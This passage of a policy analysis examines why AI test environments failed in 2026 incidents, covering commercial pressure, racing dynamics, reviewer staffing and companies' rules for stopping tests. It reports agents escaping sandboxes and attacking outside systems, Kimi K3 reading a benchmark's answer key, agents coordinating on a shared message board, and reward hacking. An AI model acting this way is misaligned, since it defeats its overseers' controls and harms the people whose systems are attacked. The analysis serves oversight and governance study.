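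AISI published its findings on 4 August, a week after the alert. The Record compares the technical report favourably with Irregular's post because it names the models, counts the actions and gives times for the detections. Irregular had complained that existing tools are poor at monitoring such tests. Justin Elze of the security company TrustedSec said that seemed like a problem to solve "before offering your testing services". AISI and Anthropic each plan an independent review by METR.

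Even so, AISI has a reputation to protect. It called the incident "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover" and said it surfaced in a controlled evaluation. But the evaluation was meant to compare two cyber ranges, and a security alert revealed the behaviour. AISI learned something important about the models largely because its environment had failed to contain them.

### The answers Kimi K3 could reach

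A third tester, Frontier Security, had a problem that mainly affected the accuracy of its results. The US company, which sells model evaluations, used benchmark software from AISI to test Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that anyone can download. Frontier meant to block most of the internet but allowed access to GitHub so the test machines could maintain their software packages. GitHub also hosted the benchmark and its answers, and Kimi K3 copied the benchmark and read the answer key instead of solving the task.

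Early news coverage, such as The Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment, researchers say*, described this as an escape. On 8 August, Frontier clarified that the list of allowed sites had left GitHub accessible. The model had used a connection the tester permitted, but for a purpose the tester hadn't intended. A score from such a run is weak evidence of hacking ability, and the tester could have found the problem by checking whether any allowed site held the answers.

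*Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) describes a dispute about blame, involving both the model's behaviour and the test's configuration. ComplexDiscovery reports that Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, said the model lacked guardrails that would have stopped it. Better guardrails might have helped, but testers can't rely on them when testing a model's full ability.

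Frontier's incentives to publish also differed from Irregular's. Anyone can download Kimi K3, so Frontier could test it without Moonshot's permission, and a striking finding could attract customers. Irregular tests unreleased models for the companies that make them, so publicity could drive clients away. Commercial interests can therefore lead one tester to announce a finding early, perhaps too dramatically, and another to say as little as possible.

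### Commercial and public testers compared

The table shows how long each fault went unnoticed, measured from the first known attack or unsanctioned action to its discovery.

| Tester and models | Funding | Intended network access | Actual access | How the fault was found | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular, Anthropic's models | Commercial, with venture capital | None | Open internet | Anthropic searched old transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure | About 7 months for the January attack, 3 for the April one |
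| Irregular, Google's models | As above | Not published in detail | Open internet | Irregular told Google in late July | About 2 months |
| Irregular, OpenAI's and Meta's models | As above | None for OpenAI; Meta calls the access inadvertent | Open internet | Irregular told both companies in late July | Test dates not published |
| AISI, seven models from several developers | UK government | Open internet | Open internet | General security monitoring flagged unusual traffic | Up to 3 days, then about an hour to contain |
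| Frontier Security, Kimi K3 | Commercial | A short list of allowed sites | As configured, but one site held the answers | Frontier found that the model had read the answers | Not published |

AISI's case shows that a tester with no product to sell can still run a poorly contained environment. Removing the profit motive would not, on its own, have closed AISI's connection or made its staff revisit an old decision. Irregular needed to verify a setting that everyone believed was correct, and AISI needed to question one that everyone already knew about. Testers can easily put off either check, whoever pays for the test.

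AISI's quicker detection is weaker evidence that public testers are more careful. About 1 in 12 of its runs included an unsanctioned action, compared with fewer than 1 in 10,000 of Irregular's. Frequent misbehaviour is much easier to notice, and AISI's agent happened to set off an alarm. The two testers also used different tasks and a different mix of models, so the gap between the rates is little evidence of which environment was better designed.

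A government institute faces pressure too. Besides the short testing windows mentioned earlier, AISI gains standing by finding dangerous abilities first, which gives it a reason to test models under permissive conditions. AISI hasn't said that a deadline affected the July evaluation, and a comparison of two cyber ranges seems less urgent than a test that could delay a launch. Habit and the wish for a realistic test are better supported explanations for this incident than haste.

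Irregular and AISI differed most clearly in what they told the public. AISI published a detailed account within a week of its alert, while Irregular has not said how many incidents it had. This fits the idea that a contractor has more to lose from openness, but AI companies also differed in how quickly they published. Anthropic published six days after identifying its first three incidents, while Google waited about seven weeks after learning of its own.

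These cases also came to light because something went wrong, so we can't tell from them whether commercial testers fail more often than public ones. To find out, we would need comparable figures from many testers, including those that have reported no incidents. Some of the data may already exist in old transcripts. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI had scanned about 40,000 of its own transcripts for similar behaviour.

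## How does commercial pressure reach the test environment?

Commercial pressure may make weak test environments more common, but it can't be the only cause, because AISI had nothing to sell and still ran a poorly contained test. A release date can leave less time for testing, and a company may care more about fast research than well-isolated machines. High scores help sell a model, which can draw attention away from the environment that produced them. A company may also relax its own rules because a rival has moved ahead.

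The evidence for these routes is uneven. Companies have themselves described the cost of isolation and published their rules about rivals. Reports of shortened testing rest largely on anonymous sources, and the link between sales and weak environments is mostly theoretical.

### When skipping the checks pays

In a hypothetical case, a company is about to test a new model. Ten days of extra checks on the test environment would cost it $50 million, mainly in delayed sales, and would cut the chance of a serious incident from 3% to 1%. If an incident would cost the company $1 billion in repairs, legal claims and lost business, the checks would save it $20 million on average. That is $30 million less than they cost, so a company that considers only its own losses would skip them.

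If the incident also did $4 billion of harm to other people, such as the owners of systems that the agents damage, the total loss would be $5 billion. The checks would prevent an average of $100 million of that loss, twice what they cost. They would be worth doing for society as a whole, but the company would still lose $30 million by doing them.

The company would break even if its own loss from an incident were $2.5 billion, for instance because a court made it pay $1.5 billion of the harm to others. It would also break even if staff could finish equally good checks in four days at the same daily cost.

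This calculation depends on the 2 percentage points, which the company has to guess. If its engineers wrongly believe that no agent could get out of the sandbox, they will estimate the benefit of the checks as near zero and skip them, as a selfish company might, however much they care about other people.

### Research speed and isolation

OpenAI said in July 2026 that its new controls had slowed research, and its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave more detail in August. After the Hugging Face incident, the company paused work in its research clusters wherever a frontier model could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then reviewed each job to decide whether it could resume. A significant number of jobs were still waiting in mid-August.

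The company also expanded its monitoring, which it estimates adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. At that rate, monitoring a test that used $1 million of computing would cost about $200,000.

This is the best evidence that isolation and speed conflict, because it comes from the company affected. But OpenAI published it after a serious incident, when it had reason to show that it was making sacrifices, and didn't give the total cost in dollars. The statement also doesn't show that OpenAI had previously rejected these controls as too expensive. OpenAI says it had focused its earlier monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, so it may have misjudged the risks rather than tried to save money.

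Interruptions are probably more disruptive now than they were a few years ago, because agents do much of the research. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work. By that measure, a control that stopped all the agents would halt about three-quarters of the effort. The median researcher was spending more than $600 a day on computing for agents, and those at the 90th percentile more than $7,000.

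Anthropic has said that by spring 2026 it was building training environments faster than it could vet them. A person had to judge each environment that the automated review flagged, and problems arose faster than staff could fix them. Some reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use longer. In April, Anthropic froze changes to these environments for about a month, during which it flagged more than 10% of them for faults such as broken tasks and misconfigurations.

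Those environments were for training, not capability evaluation, but the same shortage of reviewers could easily affect evaluation environments too. The freeze also counts in Anthropic's favour, since the company gave up a month of changes before any public incident forced it to.

Some of the hurry has little to do with sales. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that the strongest reason to train smarter models quickly is to build defences against dangerous AI. A researcher who believed this would resist delays even at a company with no products. Pachocki also thinks that no developer can responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer, because monitoring and alignment (making models behave as intended) are not good enough.

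### Release dates and the time left for testing

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time for safety testing. The Decoder's summary of the story, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, reports that GPT-4 had six months of testing, while testers of the newer o3 had only days. People involved said the tests had become less thorough and OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. The story drew on eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). One current tester, quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, said this was when the company "should be more cautious, not less".

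The sources also questioned what OpenAI was testing. The company had promised to give models special training on dangerous biology tasks to see the most they could do, but it had reportedly done so only with older, weaker models. It had also run some tests on checkpoints, or unfinished versions of a model. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made testing more efficient. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

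Automation is a reasonable explanation for part of the change, since software can run in hours tests that once took people weeks. It is less useful for deciding whether last year's network rules still suit the current model. Eight sources are a fair number for a report of this kind, but they were anonymous, and the published summaries cover safety testing in general, with little about sandboxes.

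A short testing period may compromise the test environment more than it compromises the tests. Suppose a careful check of a sandbox takes two working days. That is less than 2% of a six-month testing period, but 40% of a five-day one. A tester who is short of time can run fewer attempts at each task and still publish a score, but a partial check of the network settings may miss an important connection.

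More than a year later, outside testers were making similar complaints. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some get days with a model before its release, when they used to get weeks. Several testers often have to share one usage-capped connection to the model, so they can't run large evaluations in the time they have. The New York Times report on OpenAI's executives, described earlier, gives a more direct link to commercial pressure.

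But testing time has not always become shorter. OpenAI, for example, held up a commercial product when it delayed Astra. The 2025 reports are therefore poor evidence of how long OpenAI tests its models today.

Safety rules can create deadlines too. The change history in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, shows that an earlier version required a full round of evaluations every three months. Anthropic found that this pushed teams to test often instead of testing more comprehensively and improving their methods. In October 2024, it lengthened the interval to six months.

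### Scores and the work nobody measures

Economists have a general explanation for why teams neglect this kind of work. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) describes an employer who wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them. In one example, a homeowner who hires a builder can easily see whether the builder finishes on time, but not how much care went into the work.

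In the model, the worker's pay is αx + β. Here x is measured performance, α is the reward for each unit of it, and β is a fixed wage. The model makes these assumptions:

- The worker decides how to divide effort between the measured and unmeasured tasks, and the personal cost depends only on the total effort.
- The worker will do a certain amount of work without any bonus, and will divide it however the employer asks.
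- The unmeasured task is essential, so the job is worth nothing to the employer if the worker neglects it completely.

With any positive reward α, the worker can earn more only by spending extra time on the measured task. The worker therefore puts all their effort into that task, and the job becomes worthless. With no reward, the worker does the basic amount of work and divides it between the two tasks as asked. The employer therefore does best by paying a fixed wage, even if this means less effort on the measured task.

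A less extreme version lets the worker put some effort into both tasks. If the employer can measure the first task without error, the best reward for it is

α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂).

B₁ and B₂ are the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₂ is how much harder one task becomes as the worker does more of the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task gets harder as the worker does more of it. If B₁ is 10, B₂ is 8 and C₁₂/C₂₂ is one half, the best reward is 6, but an employer who ignored the unmeasured task would pay 10. If the tasks make each other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the reward should be higher than 10.

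In AI testing, managers can count completed evaluations and compare scores, but they can't easily see whether someone thought hard about the sandbox. A team praised mainly for fast results will tend to spend less time on the environment. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe factory workers who are paid per item and neglect the machines they share. A shared package store can be neglected in the same way if every research team depends on it but none gets credit for maintaining it.

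How far the model applies depends on how AI companies reward their evaluators, which they rarely disclose. Many evaluators also care about safety for its own sake, and the model allows for this by assuming that people willingly do some unpaid work. Its main assumption fails for some checks that are easy to measure. For example, a tester can easily try to reach an outside website from the sandbox and record the result, and a manager could require that record before every run. AISI's failure was in judging whether an old decision still made sense, which is much harder to measure.

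As another remedy, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest putting the tasks that are easy to measure in one job and the rest in another. In their model, the employer should give stronger rewards to the person whose work is easier to measure. For a testing team, this would mean assigning sandbox checks to people whose success doesn't depend on how many evaluations they finish.

There is little evidence that sales affect test environments. In the July Axios report, Amin Karbasi, chief AI scientist at the technology company Cisco, says that if every model scores 95% on a benchmark, developers may be training their models on it. A score gained this way could help market a model while revealing little about its ability.

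A high score in ordinary programming attracts customers, but a high score in cyberattacks can oblige the developer to restrict its product. OpenAI restricted Astra after its second test, for example. A company that wanted only a convenient result could have stopped after the first test and blamed the perfect score on leaked answers.

### Racing against rivals

A company might want to take more care but fear that a less careful rival would overtake it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this situation, in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. The reasoning can also apply to other technology races with a large prize for finishing first.

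Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

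In the simplest case, no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, because the advantage matters only if the AI works. The cost is the added risk of disaster if the team wins, and since each of the n teams is equally likely to win, this comes to ε/n. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

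s = µ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1.

At this point, no team can do better by changing its own safety level while the others keep theirs, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. The table gives the resulting chance of disaster when µ is 1.

| Number of teams | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |

In this case, more rivals and greater enmity both make disaster more likely. A higher µ makes it less likely, because skill then matters more and skimping on safety helps less. With two teams and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if the teams learn their own capabilities. When everyone's capabilities are public, a leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead. However, extra teams can lower the risk if teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters enough, since only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less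 likely to win.

These percentages are not forecasts for AI companies. The model has a single race and one winner, while real developers release one AI system after another and can earn a great deal from second place. It also assumes that every precaution slows a team down, and it leaves out laws, customers and agreements between the teams. Still, it adds a second reason for neglecting safety to the one in the invented example about skipped checks, where other people bear most of the harm. The racing teams all suffer from a disaster, yet they still cut safety because losing to a rival hurts them as well.

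Developers' own rules show that this concern is real. When OpenAI updated its framework for dangerous capabilities in April 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that the update as a whole divided safety experts: some praised its clearer risk categories and others voiced concern.

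The clause may not last. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called this framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but in August Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting it.

Anthropic changed its rules more fundamentally. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company used to promise to pause development if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time. It dropped this promise in February 2026. Semafor quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

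In the version of the policy that took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic reasons that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen.

Anthropic still commits to delaying a highly capable model in some situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks its lead is significant. If it has strong evidence that all its closest competitors can make such an argument, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good. If a single competitor adopts a better precaution, Anthropic will try to match it but doesn't promise to delay the model until it does. Under the policy, Anthropic would also strongly consider pausing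 in other cases.

These documents are good evidence that rivals can influence a developer's safety rules, because the developers wrote the conditions themselves. They are weaker evidence about test environments, because both sets of provisions mainly concern how much protection a model needs before further development or release, and neither allows staff to skip a sandbox check. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* even requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the "Critical" level, whether or not the company plans to release it. Rivals could still affect test environments indirectly if managers want results sooner because a competitor is about to launch.

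### Commercial reasons for care

Good environments can also protect a company's profits. Theft is probably the clearest case, since a rival or hostile government that copied a model would gain something the developer had spent a fortune to build. In April 2026, Anthropic's security team started a company-wide effort to strengthen defences, partly because it expected the company's Mythos model to attract well-resourced attackers. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to its usual work.

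Some of these measures also helped with containment. Anthropic set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, which makes it harder for someone to steal a model and for an agent to reach the internet. But the company admits that the effort missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". Anthropic secured its own systems first because it wanted to protect its property, but the environment that put strangers at risk belonged to a contractor.

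Developers also have a commercial reason to fix environments that reward cheating, because customers don't want a model that fakes its work. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking, then changed the environments and resumed from an earlier point.

Reputation gives companies another reason to pay for preventing incidents, but only if they expect the public to find out. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) notes that new laws in California and New York require companies to report a critical safety incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. Those laws did not require OpenAI to disclose the attack on Hugging Face.

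Customers can insist on better test environments when they know what to ask for. Anthropic, for example, paused outside testing firms' cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and asked the firms to commit to new practices. Businesses that buy AI models have less leverage because they usually can't inspect the developer's test environment. They may also care more about whether an agent is safe on their own systems than about how the developer tested it.

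A public listing could strengthen or weaken testing. Investors would want to know about risks that might lead to lawsuits or halt research, and a serious incident could lower the share price. But they would also compare sales every quarter and could punish a delayed release. Which pressure is stronger would depend partly on how much the company had to reveal about its testing.

In the invented example, all of these reasons raise the company's own loss from an incident above $1 billion. The checks would become profitable if that loss exceeded $2.5 billion. OpenAI's long interruption to its research suggests that a company's own loss from a failure can be larger than it expects, so some developers may now take more care without any new rules.

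### Novelty and plain error

Commercial pressure may also have had little to do with the failures, since even a company with no deadlines could fail to anticipate what a model might do. In July, OpenAI said its agents had got out through an unknown software flaw, which a routine check for known weaknesses would have missed. An anonymous OpenAI employee quoted by Booth says the company always tries to fix the gaps it finds but can't anticipate everything a creative model might do.

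But the same employee weakens the argument by saying that related incidents had been happening inside OpenAI for a while. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI contractor, calls sandboxes "notoriously insecure" and says the environment was never truly sealed because it was linked to a service for downloading software. Khlaaf previously audited the kind of systems used in nuclear power plants, which often have no physical connection to the internet. OpenAI knew in late May that agents were exploiting a flaw to reach the internet, so the danger of relying on a connected service was not new in July. The novelty of the problem also can't explain why OpenAI's staff let the evaluation continue after the June alert.

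Hindsight may make that decision look worse than it was. The Next Web reported that OpenAI qualified its admission about the early signals with the phrase "with the benefit of hindsight". Readers now know which alert came before a break-in, but the people on duty saw it among other alerts and had to guess whether it mattered.

Error is a good explanation for Irregular's open connection, since neither Irregular nor Anthropic appears to have chosen it, but pressure can make errors more likely. Anthropic found that it had accidentally trained some models on their own chain of thought, which it tries to avoid because it could teach them to hide their reasoning. It traced the mistake to misconfigurations, and while doing so found other problems caused by messy code that had built up over time. Teams often put off tidying their code when they are in a hurry, but they also do this when they have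 plenty of time.

Dates could help separate these explanations. If release deadlines cause faults, environments that teams build or approve shortly before a launch should have more faults than environments from quieter months. If novelty is the main cause, faults should increase when a much more capable model arrives, even if no launch is near. Anthropic could start by comparing its release calendar with the dates when its teams built the environments it flagged during its April freeze.

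## How do staffing and lines of authority decide what is checked and stopped?

A fault in a test environment does less harm if staff have time to find it early and can either stop the test themselves or quickly reach someone with the authority to do so. In spring 2026, Anthropic had too few reviewers for the environments it was building. OpenAI's staff noticed agents reaching the internet, but the company took weeks to act.

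### When reviewers can't keep up

Suppose a company's teams submit 120 new environments a week and its reviewers can check 90. The backlog grows by 30 a week, so after eight weeks 240 environments are waiting. A new one then waits more than two and a half weeks for review. If one in ten is faulty, about 24 of those in the queue have undetected faults.

If the company hired enough extra staff to review a total of 130 environments a week, it would still need another 24 weeks to clear the queue. If it stopped all new submissions instead, its existing reviewers could clear the queue in under three weeks. It would be easier to let teams use environments before they are reviewed, or to ask reviewers to spend a quarter less time on each one, which would raise their output to 120 a week and stop the backlog growing. Managers under pressure may prefer these two options because neither would delay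 anyone's work.

Anthropic faced a similar problem with its environments for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for doing them well. It responded with the month-long freeze described earlier, during which it rebuilt the review process and the system that runs the environments. It asked the people who had built environments to test and fix them, and it required a new certification for every repaired environment before it went back into training.

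The freeze may also have worked by making repairs the most useful thing the builders could do. Repairing old environments normally takes time away from building new ones, but during the freeze new work couldn't enter training.

Some of Anthropic's reviewers looked at faulty environments and wrongly dismissed the software's warnings, so extra time doesn't prevent every mistake. A reviewer with a long queue can dismiss a warning in a moment, whereas upholding it means explaining the fault to the builder and checking the repair. Anthropic hasn't said whether workload caused these mistakes, and some of the faults may have been hard to recognise. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning, which should help with either cause.

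Poor review of training environments can also make later tests more dangerous. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could easily have done so. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. It behaved worse than it had before this training, and worse than several of Anthropic's public models. Ordinary training mixes faulty environments with sound ones, so the effect should be weaker in practice.

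These were all training environments, so the lesson may not carry over completely to capability evaluations. A developer can freeze changes to training for a month more easily than it can postpone an evaluation that it needs before a release. But training and evaluation environments both need someone other than the builder to check the tasks, scoring and network settings. Anthropic found similar faults in its own recent evaluations when it searched their transcripts after the July incidents. Models had used various sandbox misconfigurations, though none of these had led to a break-in outside the sandbox.

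Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives the size or pay of its evaluation teams in its account of the summer's incidents. Outsiders can't tell whether those teams were understaffed or lost people to better-paid work elsewhere in the company. The most useful figure would be the number of environments each reviewer handles, since even a large team can fall behind if other teams build environments faster than it can review them.

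### What 150 extra engineers missed

In the same months, Anthropic quickly moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and took some researchers off training to work on safeguards and security. The security team directed this effort and could override other work, including research. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual jobs.

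Yet, as the company admits, the effort missed evaluations, above all those run by third parties. Anthropic was watching only some high-risk evaluations live.

So the number of engineers probably mattered less here than what they had to protect. The results Anthropic lists concern its own computing clusters, accounts and internal services. A security team that works through everything its company owns will miss a contractor's test machines, and an evaluation team may assume that the contractor has secured them.

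In Irregular's tests, the configuration of the environment was almost the only protection. Anthropic says it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense". If one person makes a mistake in such a setup, nobody else is likely to catch it.

### Problems that fall between teams

A developer usually has separate teams for security, alignment and evaluation, each looking for different things. Security staff watch for intruders and data theft, alignment researchers study whether models behave as intended, and evaluators try to measure ability accurately. If an agent starts scanning the network during a hacking test, evaluators may see the scan as effort on the task, while an alignment researcher might see it as a breach of the model's limits. The security team may lose interest once it has traced the scan to an approved test.

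OpenAI's staff were in roughly this position in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. An internal team saw disallowed internet access in May, but the leaders responsible for incidents still did not know about the agents' message board in early July. OpenAI now says that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can require specialists from several fields.

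OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document on how the company meets its legal duties, similarly separates the response plan for AI safety incidents from the one for cybersecurity incidents. An incident in which agents take over a software service could fall under either plan. The safety plan allowed employees to report a possible incident, so the team that noticed the problem in May had a formal way to report it. OpenAI hasn't said whether the team did so.

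An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company carefully monitored the actions of its internal coding agents, but ran models under evaluation on a separate system that it did not monitor by default. This broadly matches OpenAI's account of which work its chain-of-thought monitors covered. Where monitoring is optional, someone on each evaluation has to ask for it and accept the extra cost. They may not think of it, or may assume that the sandbox makes it unnecessary.

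Another dispute concerns who has an overall view of these risks. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI denies this and says that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams now handle the separate subjects.

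Putting one person in charge of cyber testing could speed up a decision about a single cyber test. It may work less well when the fault is in a service that all the tests use, because only the head of safety would be in a position to see the whole problem. The reported change came at the end of July, so it can't have caused the earlier failures.

### OpenAI's new rules for stopping a test

After the incident, OpenAI changed what happens when its monitoring system finds something worrying:

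1. The system aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity coming to light.
2. The most severe alerts, such as a likely breach of a critical security boundary, page the safety, security and research teams at any hour.
3. The people paged may end the experiment. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
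4. If nobody responds, software will end the evaluation. OpenAI was still building this part in August.

The monitoring behind these rules is mandatory for reinforcement learning and evaluations that give tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, OpenAI extended it to all use with tools.

The pause rule changes who has to make a case. Under the old arrangement, someone had to argue for stopping a test, and now someone has to show that it is safe to continue. An invented example shows why this can make sense even if most alerts are false. Suppose that pausing an evaluation for an afternoon costs $20,000, and that letting a real breach continue costs $5 million. The company should pause whenever the chance of a real breach is above

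20,000 / 5,000,000 = 0.4%, or 1 in 250.

If 1 alert in 100 is real, each pause costs $20,000 and avoids an average loss of $50,000. But an engineer who pauses for every alert will interrupt colleagues for nothing 99 times out of 100, and may soon become reluctant to do it. A fixed rule makes pausing easier, because colleagues can blame the rule instead of the engineer.

However, the rule applies only to the most severe alerts, so its effect depends on how OpenAI rates them. The June alert reported network scanning, which could look minor in a hacking test. OpenAI's planned list of behaviours that require escalation includes attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. Responders found evidence of both in June, so the new system would probably have sent the case to more senior people after the responders investigated. OpenAI hasn't published the severity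 levels, and a research team that dislikes interruptions would have a reason to argue for a high threshold.

OpenAI also plans to decide who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems, notify people affected and approve a restart. Naming who approves a restart would be an important change, because OpenAI has never said who approved the one on 7 July. It hasn't yet published which job carries each of these rights, or what happens if the heads of research and security disagree.

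By November, OpenAI had built a faster way to carry out a decision to intervene on a model. *Control Room* describes a central system connected to every research job that runs a model, including evaluations. The system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of the decision, and also if the system itself fails. A complete central list of running jobs should also help staff find every copy of a model, which OpenAI at first failed to do in July.

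The French journalist Olivier (2026), in *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter*, says one reason for OpenAI's new system for stopping its AIs was an alert that had not led to the expected stop. But a faster way to stop the run would not have changed the 27 June advice to let it continue.

Anthropic lets software make the first decision about whether to stop a run. When its new classifier detects a model trying to escape a test environment, or unexpectedly gaining internet access, it blocks the action, ends the task and then alerts a person. This is much faster than waiting for staff to agree, and a false alarm ends only one run. But ending one run may not stop a larger problem. OpenAI's agents shared a message board, and ending one of them would have left hundreds of others running.

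### What senior bodies can see and stop

People on call can stop a run, but they can't usually decide how many reviewers the company hires or whether all evaluations need monitoring. Senior managers and the bodies that oversee them make those decisions. The table shows OpenAI's arrangement, based on its 2025 *Preparedness Framework* and later statements.

| Body | What it can do | Internal tests |
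|---|---|---|
| On-call staff | End an experiment, and pause it after a severe alert they can't dismiss | Yes, for tests with tools on the more capable models |
| Safety Advisory Group | Review test results and safeguards, and advise leadership | Mainly before a release, with some exceptions |
| Chief executive or delegate | Make final decisions and provide the resources | Yes |
| Safety and Security Committee of the board | Demand reports and review decisions, which the full board can reverse | Only if it learns about them |

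OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is a panel of safety leaders from across the company. Leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and can act without its advice, and the framework states that the group can't "filibuster". OpenAI also asks the group to make its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still reducing the risk. That is reasonable for a company that wants to release products, but it gives the group a reason to avoid recommending a broad halt.

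Timing also limits the group. Staff run the evaluations and send the group a report of the results, and the group then decides whether the model has crossed a danger threshold. It can question how robust the methods were or ask for more tests, but by then the evaluation has usually finished and any damage it caused has already happened.

The framework mainly covers releases, but it also applies to important agents that OpenAI uses only internally. The company can also choose to review an unfinished model if it expects severe risks during development. A model rated "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, but only a model rated "Critical" also needs them during development. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical", in an assessment published on 1 September. In July, the framework therefore did not clearly require safeguards during development for the research model that led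 the attack.

This approach is circular because a developer tests a model to find out whether it is dangerous enough to need strict containment, but needs that containment during the test. OpenAI's rule partly allows for this by including models that the company forecasts will reach "Critical". But the forecast has to come early enough, and a team that wants to avoid expensive controls has an incentive to forecast a lower level.

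The *Frontier Governance Framework* is similar in scope. It covers models that OpenAI has released and, "in some cases", those it uses internally, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. Its listed protections against insiders include running models in sandboxes that restrict outgoing connections by default. This described the design accurately, but agents found a way around the restriction in the same month. A board member who read the document would have had little reason to ask how well the restriction was working.

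The Safety and Security Committee has the strongest formal power, since it can require information and the board can reverse a decision. But the directors on it can't use that power on a problem they haven't heard about, and in early July even the managers in charge of incident response lacked important facts. OpenAI describes a company-wide response, with regular reports to executives, only after it had identified the scope of the attack. It hasn't said when the committee first heard about the problem.

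Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the company's board. This gives it a lot of influence over Anthropic's priorities, including how much it spends on testing, but choosing directors is too slow to stop a bad evaluation that is already running. The trustees would also need to know that the evaluation was weak. Some of this information is public. Anthropic says its August risk report, one of a regular series, covers the monitoring of its internal agents in detail.

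Google DeepMind's rules also concentrate on the model. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim*, an essay comparing the companies' policies, describes a process that starts with early-warning evaluations, then assesses the risk and the protections, and ends with a decision on whether to accept the remaining risk. The evaluations provide evidence for that decision, but whether they are safe to run is a separate question. A body that meets to judge a finished risk assessment is badly placed to answer it.

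*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early METR comparison of three developers, found that all three had set conditions for halting development if their protections were inadequate. It also found that evaluations typically took place during training as well as before and after release. The policies therefore applied to work inside the companies, but they treated evaluations mainly as a way to find dangers in the model.

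In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed 12 companies on 65 criteria, with governance as one of four main areas. They point out that new laws increasingly use these frameworks to hold companies to account. The scope of the frameworks may therefore soon matter more. If a framework barely covers internal tests, a regulator who checks the company against it may not examine those tests.

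OpenAI has begun to cover earlier stages. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case is a detailed, evidence-based argument that an activity is acceptably safe, and industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use them. The proposal concerns training, and the company calls full safety cases an aspiration. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, starts its description of the company's safeguards with sandboxes for research. Neither document existed in June, when staff had to decide what to do.

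### Whether staff will speak up

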